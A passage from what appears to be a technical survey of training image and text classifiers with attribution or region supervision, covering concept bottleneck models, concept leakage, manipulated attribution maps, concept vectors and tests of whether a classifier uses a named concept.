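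The backbone is CLIP's image encoder, with only its last block left trainable. It produces a feature vector $F(p)$ for each of 16×16 patches $p$. Each concept $c$ has a filter $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$, which give an evidence map $e_c$ and a concept score $z_c$:

$$e_c(p) = w_c^\top F(p) + b_c, \qquad z_c = \frac{1}{256}\sum_p e_c(p)$$

The concept score is the average of the map, so the map is part of the calculation rather than a later explanation of it. A linear layer predicts the class from the scores. Three losses use the annotated regions.

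The first, region-filter matching, averages the features inside a region and trains the model to pick the right concept's filter from all the filters. For a region that shows a bill, the filter for "bill" should have a higher cosine similarity with the average than the filter for "wing".

The second, spatial grounding, makes the map positive inside the region and negative outside it. With $\tilde{e}_c = e_c - b_c$ and $\text{softplus}(u) = \log(1 + e^u)$, the loss for one concept in one image is

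$$L_{\text{ground}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[ \underset{\text{inside}}{\text{mean}}\ \text{softplus}\big(-\tilde{e}_c/0.2\big) + \underset{\text{outside}}{\text{mean}}\ \text{softplus}\big(\tilde{e}_c/0.2\big) \Big]$$

Taking the two means separately gives a small bill as much weight as the large background. The three maps from the 2×2 example now have different losses, with the bias set to zero:

| Evidence map | Concept score | Grounding loss |
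|---|---|---|
| 4 on the bill, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0.35 |
| 1 in every cell | 1 | 2.51 |
| 4 on one water cell, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 3.91 |

Even a map that highlights the right region may not depend on what is there, because a transformer's patches can hold information from elsewhere in the image. The third loss addresses this by replacing the concept's region with a mixture of blur, average colours and noise, then doing the same to other regions of similar size. Training rewards a large drop in the concept score when the concept's region is replaced and little change when another region is.

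### How well the evidence-aligned units are placed

Yan and colleagues compared EA-CBM with twelve other concept bottleneck models on the same CLIP backbone. Their measure, the Concept Trustworthiness Score, uses only images that show the concept. It places a 90×90-pixel window around the peak of the concept's Grad-CAM map and counts a hit if the window touches the annotated region. The table gives the percentage of hits.

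| Dataset | Label-free model | Best of the twelve | EA-CBM without region losses | EA-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (object parts) | 55.5 | 56.0 | 39.9 | 83.2 |
| Pascal-Part (object parts) | 57.6 | 59.5 | 35.6 | 89.7 |
| MonuMAI (architecture) | 63.8 | 64.5 | 49.2 | 91.0 |
| FunnyBirds (generated birds) | 66.5 | 88.2 | 33.2 | 99.4 |
| CUB (birds) | 34.3 | 56.2 | 17.8 | 98.4 |
| CelebA (faces) | 91.3 | 91.3 | 64.8 | 99.9 |

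EA-CBM leads the best competitor by 8.6 to 42.2 points. The fourth column shows that this lead comes from the losses rather than the architecture. Removing the losses hardly changed classification accuracy, which was about 86% on CUB either way, so accuracy is little help in judging where the evidence is. Of the three losses, region-filter matching had the largest effect. Without it, the PACO-LVIS score fell from 83.6 to 60.8, based on single training runs.

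The window covers about 16% of a 224×224-pixel image, so a peak near the region often counts as a hit. On the harder test of regions covering less than 1% of the image, EA-CBM's hit rate was 83.8%, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three of the other models. These figures exclude CUB, which marks parts with points.

EA-CBM also has an advantage on this measure, because the Grad-CAM map of its concept score is the positive part of the map that the grounding loss trains. Removing regions with a procedure not used in training gives better evidence. Removing the correct region lowered the concept score by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, while removing another region lowered it by at most 0.21. Without the third loss, the drop for the correct region was only 0.10 to 0.84, although the hit rates were nearly the same, so a map can be well placed even when the unit depends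 less on the region.

A unit can also respond to the right location without representing the named concept. For example, a unit named "yellow bill" that responds to every bill would have a perfect hit rate. EA-CBM had a hit rate of 98.4% on CUB, but its average precision for predicting the concepts was only 32.1%. That was the highest of the models compared, and noisy labels probably explain part of the low precision.

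EA-CBM still beat the best competitor's usual version by 3.4 to 29.3 points when only 5% of the training images had concept labels and regions and the rest had only class labels. Yan and colleagues suggest generating the regions automatically to reduce the annotation work further, but this would reintroduce the errors of the vision-language models that generate them.

### Wing units that respond to the head

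Concept labels, like region labels, affect where a unit's evidence lies. In their October 2026 audit of CUB, Saralajew and colleagues trained their patch-based network once with species-level concept labels and once with concept labels for each photo. The table shows how often the 33×33-pixel patch behind a concept score was near the right part of the bird.

| Concepts about | Species-level labels | Photo-by-photo labels |
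|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |

When concepts are labelled by species, a network can often predict body, wing and tail concepts from the bird's head alone. The head is often enough to identify the species, and the species determines every label, including "striped wing". If each photo is labelled separately, a wing concept can be marked absent because the wing is out of view, so the head predicts it less reliably.

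Photo-by-photo labels improved the placement, but still only 8% of the patches for tail concepts and 4% of those for leg concepts were near the right part. In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether the patch was closer to the correct part than to another part with the same attribute, such as the same colour. The patch was closer to the correct part in 57% of cases with photo-by-photo labels and 52% with species-level labels, compared with about 50% for guessing.

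Blurring parts of the image confirmed the pattern for species-level labels. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

### Leakage

A concept score can also carry information about the class beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose two species of gull both have yellow bills. If the "yellow bill" unit gives 0.9 for one species and 0.7 for the other, a reader would take both scores as "yes", but the final layer can separate the species with a cut-off at 0.8. The explanation "yellow bill" is then misleading. A user who confirms that a gull of the second species has a yellow bill and sets the score to 1 would turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also states that leakage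 undermines both the interpretation of concepts and the effect of interventions.

Saralajew and colleagues estimated how much accuracy the concepts themselves can support by training classifiers on the true photo-by-photo labels for 112 concepts, without the images. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds correctly. A joint concept bottleneck model trained on the same labels reached 58.2%, and one trained on species-level labels reached 72.6%. Concept scores could support more than 37.5% accuracy, because the labels are noisy and a score can express a degree of yellowness that a yes-or-no label can't. But the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the bottleneck models' accuracy comes from information other than the concepts.

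One possible fix is to round the scores to yes or no. For the bottleneck model with photo-by-photo labels, rounding lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on the scores from 57.2% to 52.1%. With species-level labels, accuracy fell only from 69.0% to 68.5%. Those labels give each species its own list of concepts, so the yes-or-no answers can still identify the species.

Restricting the information each unit can use worked better. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier identified the species from the concept scores of networks trained only on species-level labels, without a class loss.

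| Patch behind each score | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 72.1% | 95.8% |
| 33×33 pixels | 42.8% | 90.4% |
| 17×17 pixels | 32.0% | 84.0% |
| 9×9 pixels | 15.9% | 76.2% |

Most of the class information evidently came from outside the local patch. Very small patches also made the concepts harder to recognise. Adding a class loss to the 33-pixel network raised species accuracy to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%, so joint training made the units match their named concepts less accurately.

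Leakage can also bypass the concept scores. Concept embedding models give each concept a vector as well as a score, and predict the class from the vectors. With photo-by-photo labels, one such model identified 67.5% of the birds, but a linear classifier on its scores identified only 52.2%. Blurring the relevant part of the bird changed this type of model's species prediction in 19.4% of cases. Its concept scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, so they gave little indication of what had changed.

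Region supervision does not rule out leakage. EA-CBM classifies 86.0% of CUB birds correctly from its concept scores, but it trains those scores jointly with the class loss, and its patches can contain information from the whole image. Its units may therefore respond to the right part of the bird and still encode the species.

Some leakage may be unavoidable if the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, California gulls and Western gulls have nearly identical labels, so a classifier can separate them only with information that the labels leave out. Saralajew and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts, rather than treating all of it as a fault.

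## Testing whether a better map means a better reason

Once an attribution map is a training target, a better map is no longer good evidence that the model is predicting for a better reason. Suppose a classifier recognises waterbirds by the water, and training adds a loss that rewards attribution on the bird. The classifier can lower this loss by starting to rely on the bird, or by changing only what the attribution method picks up, so that the map moves to the bird while the prediction still depends on the water.

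### Changing the map but not the reason

A variant of the earlier waterbird example shows how this can happen with input gradients. As before, $b$ is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and $g$ is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The classifier predicts "waterbird" when the score $s$ is positive, but the score is now

$$s = 0.1\,b + h(g)$$

where $h$ is −1 for $g$ below −0.5, +1 for $g$ above 0.5, and a straight line in between. In every image $g$ is either 1 or −1, and $h$ is flat at both values. The gradient is therefore 0.1 for the bird and 0 for the background. A gradient map puts all the evidence on the bird, and a penalty on the background gradient costs nothing. But a waterbird on land scores 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the classifier gets it wrong. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in the background, while the prediction depends on a large one.

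CAM maps can go wrong in a different way, by highlighting a place the evidence didn't come from. Suppose a 2×2 grid has the bird at the top left and water at the bottom right, and a channel responds to the water with an activation of 2. If later layers move that activation to the top left cell, the CAM map highlights the bird, even though replacing the water with land would still remove the evidence. Deep layers can move activations like this because each cell's receptive field may cover most of the image.

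Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, deliberately produced misleading maps in real networks. They took three classifiers already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{d} \left\| H - m \right\|^2$$

where $H$ is the attribution map for the correct class, $d$ is the number of cells in it, and $m$ is a mask that marks the outer frame of the picture. The second phase of R4RR has the same structure, with a teacher map in place of the frame and a different measure of distance.

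The table shows results for a ResNet-50. Its middle columns give the share of 10,000 validation images for which each kind of map came close to the frame mask.

| Map used in the loss | Grad-CAM | LRP | Gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 76.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 74.2% |
| LRP | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% | 73.0% |

Accuracy fell by only two to three points, although the maps now highlighted a part of the picture that rarely contains the object. Training on Grad-CAM hardly changed the maps from the other two methods, while training on LRP changed the maps from all three to some degree. In another version, Heo and colleagues used collages of elephants and fire engines and swapped the maps for the two classes. The swap worked on about 95% of images in a VGG-19 trained on LRP maps, but failed almost completely in a DenseNet-121.

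To find out whether the reasons had changed too, Heo and colleagues ran a test similar to the deletion tests described earlier. They used a DenseNet-121 they had trained to give low Grad-CAM scores to the pixels that originally scored highest. Removing pixels in the order of the original map affected the manipulated network almost exactly as it did the original one. The order given by the manipulated map did worse than a random order. So this network still relied on much the same pixels as before, and its new map was wrong. Heo and colleagues report this check for only one of the manipulated networks.

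Some maps are harder to manipulate. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image, and manipulating its maps convincingly lowered top-five accuracy by about ten points. In the example with $h(g)$, large enough noise would sometimes push $g$ into the steep part of the function and reveal the dependence on the background.

These experiments show that a network's attribution map can fail to reflect the reasons for its predictions, but not how often this happens when researchers are trying to improve those reasons. The risk seems greatest when the training data are fully biased, because the classification loss then doesn't favor changing the reasons over changing only the map.

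### Scoring a model with the map it was trained on

R4RR's Pointing Game score comes from the same CAM map that its loss trains, so a high score shows only that the loss worked on new images. The score would be just as high if the map had changed but the model's reasons for its predictions had not. GALS's original evaluation was a better test because GALS trained on input gradients but took its Pointing Game maps from RISE. Yang used RISE for the thesis's example pictures, but not for the scores.

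Better maps also don't always come with better accuracy. On the 95% version of Waterbirds, AFR had a lower hit rate than GALS (63.9% versus 69.4%) but a much higher worst-group accuracy.

Hundal and colleagues also found that better maps did not reliably bring higher accuracy. CAMAL's maps were much better than those of the baseline trained on regions from CLIP, but it was more accurate in only nine of 18 combinations of network and dataset. They also removed and restored pixels in the order given by each network's map. The area under the confidence curve was 39% lower for CAMAL when they removed pixels, and 35% higher when they restored them. This test gives better evidence than overlap because it measures how the network responds when the image changes. But the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment does not show which network would perform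 better on unfamiliar backgrounds.

### Text classifiers trained on marked words

The most direct study of this problem uses text instead of images. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a language model to tell positive from negative film reviews. Each training sentence came with a set of words that justify its label, derived from human annotations. They added a loss term that rewarded attribution to those words, then examined the trained classifiers with attribution methods they had not used in training.

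They compared several attribution methods as training targets. One was the attention in the top layer, which shows only the last step of the computation. Another was attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers. They also tried two ways of training. Joint training adds the two losses together, as GALS and R4RR do. Constrained training minimises the classification loss but requires the explanation loss to stay close to the lowest value it can reach:

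$$\min_\theta L_{\text{class}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b$$

The table shows averages over 15 runs. Agreement is the AUC for separating marked from unmarked words by their attribution, so chance is 50. DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the whole network, was not a training target. The last column gives the F1 score on a separate set of longer film reviews.

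| Training | Agreement, trained method | Agreement, DecompX | F1 on longer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marked words | 35.6 (attention), 27.9 (rollout) | 57.5 | 91.0 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6 | 57.8 | 93.1 |
| Joint, rollout | 28.7 | 57.4 | 92.7 |
| Constrained, attention | 87.6 | 56.8 | 90.6 |
| Constrained, rollout | 89.1 | 81.3 | 89.6 |

Joint training on attention moved the attention to the marked words and made the classifier slightly more accurate on new reviews, but the DecompX score hardly changed. Checking only attention and accuracy would therefore have made the training look successful. A layer-by-layer analysis showed that only the top layer had changed. By that layer, the vector for a marked word can already contain information from the rest of the sentence, so the network can attend to the marked word and still use the other words. This is similar to moving the water signal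 into the bird's cell in an image model.

Rollout is harder to satisfy in this way because it covers every layer. Under joint training, the explanation loss had little effect on the network. Under constrained training, the network relied more on the marked words according to all the attribution methods, but its F1 score fell on all four sets of new reviews used to test classification.

Ferreira and colleagues also found no clear relationship between how much a classifier relied on the marked words and its F1 score on new reviews. The gains from joint training were small compared with the variation between runs, and seem to come mainly from fewer very bad runs. The extra loss may therefore help for a reason unrelated to the marked words.

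The study covers one language model and one task, and its data contained no planted shortcut. In an ordinary review, the unmarked words often contain useful evidence, which a classifier loses by ignoring them. Ignoring the water in Waterbirds should help, because it is misleading by design. The lower F1 scores are therefore weak evidence about methods like R4RR, but the finding about attention applies to any loss that acts on a map from a single layer, as R4RR's does.

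### What the features at a location contain

A map can correctly show which cell the classifier uses and still mislead if that cell contains information about something else. In rhetoric, metonymy means letting one thing stand for something related to it, such as a part for the whole. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for image features that come from one part of an object but describe the whole object.

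To measure this, they divided photos of birds and faces into parts and computed the features of each part in two ways. In *late masking*, the whole photo goes through a vision transformer, and the features inside the part are then averaged. In *early masking*, each part can exchange information only with itself at every layer, so its features cannot describe anything outside it. A linear classifier then predicts attributes such as wing colour from the features of each part. The part specificity is

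$$\text{PS} = \text{mAP}_{\text{right part}} - \text{mAP}_{\text{other parts}}$$

where mAP is the mean average precision of the predictions. If features from the wing predict wing colour with a precision of 0.50 and features from the head predict it with 0.48, the specificity is only 0.02.

A low value could mean that head and wing colours are correlated in real birds. Early masking controls for this, because any success with the wrong part must then come from such correlations. The table compares three pretrained transformers. MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images.

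| Model | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With late masking, the wrong part is almost as informative as the right one. The difference is especially clear for faces, where attributes such as wearing a hat and smiling are largely unrelated.

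Aniraj and colleagues checked whether the part of a chest X-ray that best predicted a disease overlapped with the area radiologists had marked. For a transformer trained on chest X-rays, the two overlapped in 53% of cases with late masking and 62% with early masking. The team also trained a two-stage model that first finds the parts and then processes each one separately. Its overlap rate was 76%, compared with 58% for the first stage alone, but it used roughly twice as much computation.

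These results show that information about the whole object is available in each part, but they don't show that a given classifier uses it. The study also covers transformers, while R4RR's experiments used ResNets. Still, it weakens the case for treating a map that highlights the bill as evidence about the bill, and it helps explain why EA-CBM needed a separate loss based on replacing regions of the image.

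Even when the features are purely local, their location does not identify the concept. *TextCAM* (2025) describes two classifiers on one shared network, one for shape and one for colour. The two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical for pictures of a blue cube and a red ball, since both maps marked the object.

### Concept vectors trained without the concept

Concept vectors avoid the problem of location but have a similar one, because a vector's name may not match what it represents. Researchers usually judge a vector by how accurately it separates images with the concept from images without it. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows that a vector can separate these images accurately without representing the concept.

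The researchers tested 148 object concepts in a ResNet-50. For each concept, they trained an ordinary vector on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected 50 images without the object that this vector wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second vector with these mistakes as the positive examples. Although the second vector was trained without any images of the object, it detected the object in new images with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary vector and 50% for guessing.

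The two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. By comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. In visualisations, the ordinary vector for "car" responded to roads and vegetation as well as cars.

The similarity comes partly from the design, because the first vector chose the second one's training images. Some of the mistakes may also have looked like the concept itself, as a truck looks like a car, instead of only sharing its surroundings. A test with new backgrounds is therefore more convincing. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, the accuracy of ordinary vectors fell from 83% to 55%. Vectors trained with outlines of the object fell less, from 63% to 59%. The best version, which also used the same weights at every position, reached only 61%. Pasting an object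 onto a random background makes an unusual image, which may account for part of the drop.

A mixed vector can also mislead TCAV. Suppose that one direction in a layer stands for cars and another for roads, and the vector named "car" is (0.8, 0.6). If a class score depends only on the road, its gradient is (0, 1), and the sensitivity to "car" is

$$0 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 0.6$$

This is positive for every image, so the TCAV score for "car" is 1, the highest possible. In Concept Distillation, a classifier with this gradient would have a cosine of 0.6 with the "car" vector, not far below the 0.8 for a classifier that uses only the car. Training with such a vector can therefore strengthen or weaken the wrong thing.

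The vectors do carry some meaning, though. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that moving activations along the "dog" vector raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time and those of most other classes close to 50% of the time.

### Cues that nobody suspected

The tests so far assume that the researcher knows which cue to worry about. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can reveal a cue that the viewer does not expect. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos, and added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class.

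They first confirmed that each classifier really used its cue, with a measure that needs no attribution map. The *spurious score* for a cue $c$ and its class $j$ is

$$SC_{c,j} = P\big(\text{prediction for } x \text{ with } c \text{ added is } j \;\big|\; \text{prediction for } x \text{ is not } j\big)$$

where $x$ is an image without the cue. If adding the tag changes 90 out of 100 such predictions to class $j$, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a classifier as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if its scores for all the cues were below 0.1.

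Attribution maps highlighted the tag and the stripes when the images contained them, so the maps can help confirm a suspicion. They were much less useful for the blur. Maps of images without the cue did not reliably show that the classifier was relying on it. TCAV had the same weakness, because it only tests the concepts someone thinks to include.

The maps also highlighted the tag when the classifier did not rely on it. The researchers compared gradient maps of tagged dog photos with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 for the classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that did not. A highlighted tag was therefore no evidence that the classifier used it. TCAV was less prone to this error.

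In one study, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants were in two groups, and only one knew that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. The table gives median ratings. Influence functions show the training images that affected a prediction most.

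| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Classifier with shortcut, no warning | Classifier with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV made people somewhat more doubtful about the classifier with the shortcut, but not enough to reject it. With a warning, only TCAV led them to reject it.

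Unexpected cues can still be found, despite the results from Adebayo and colleagues. Achtibat and colleagues came across the ImageNet watermarks without looking for them, by ranking example images by a channel's relevance. Adebayo and colleagues did not test that method, which had the advantage of showing images that contained the cue.

### Evidence from changed behaviour

The best reply to the objection is that some of these methods change predictions as well as maps. If a method changed only the map, the classifier's accuracy in each group would be the same as with ordinary training. R4RR's worst-group accuracy on the 100% version of Waterbirds was more than twice that of ordinary training, so it must have changed more than the map there.

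Reversing the task is a good way to check whether the extra loss just helps in some general way, as it may have done with the film reviews. Rao and colleagues trained classifiers on the same fully biased Waterbirds images. They rewarded some for using evidence inside the box around the bird, then tested whether they could tell landbirds from waterbirds. They rewarded others for using evidence *outside* the box, then tested whether they could tell land from water. Accuracy rose in both cases. Petryk and colleagues got a similar result by changing GALS's prompts from birds to landscapes. A general benefit would not explain why the classifier follows whichever region the researchers choose.

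The gains from Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning carried over to held-out classes, which had no concept masks. The network had therefore learned something general, but not necessarily anything about the named concepts.

Behavioural tests on Waterbirds have a similar limit. High accuracy on images of waterbirds on land shows that the classifier no longer depends much on the background, but not whether it uses the bill, the feet or the overall shape of the bird. It might even use traces left in both the training and test images when the birds were cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds.

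### Ranking the tests

The table orders four kinds of test from weakest to strongest as evidence that a classifier uses a named concept.

| Test | What a good result shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation score | The map highlights the right region | The change may be cosmetic, especially if training used the same kind of map |
| A different attribution method | The change is not limited to one way of computing the map | Related methods can be wrong together, and location does not identify the concept |
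| Accuracy when the cue is reversed | Predictions no longer depend on that cue | The classifier may have switched to another cue |
| Intervention on the region or unit | The prediction depends on what was changed | The intervention may change other things too |

For the second test, the attribution methods should work in different ways. Heo and colleagues changed gradient maps by training on LRP maps, and they note that all the methods they tested depend on gradients in some form. A method that hides parts of the image, such as RISE, is a more independent check on a classifier trained with CAM or Grad-CAM.

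To run the third test, someone has to know the cue and find or make images in which it points to the wrong class. This is the most practical test of whether a classifier will work in new conditions, and it needs no attribution map.

Interventions can be more specific. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) describes CLIP's image vectors as combinations of a few named concepts. Removing concepts linked to land backgrounds, such as "bamboo", raised a classifier's accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 60%, so the classifier had relied on information labeled with those names. It still misclassified 40% of these birds, perhaps because other concepts contained some of the same information, as other units probably did in the melanoma classifier.

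Testing a claim such as "this classifier uses its yellow-bill unit to recognise the species" requires changing both the image and the unit. Suppose recolouring the bill black lowers the unit's activation from 3 to 0 and the species score by 2, while recolouring the wing changes neither. This supports the unit's name and shows that the bill's colour affects the prediction. The second test keeps the original photo and sets only the unit to 0. If the species score again falls by 2, the unit can account for the whole effect. If it falls by only 0.5, most of the information about the bill probably reaches the prediction through other units.
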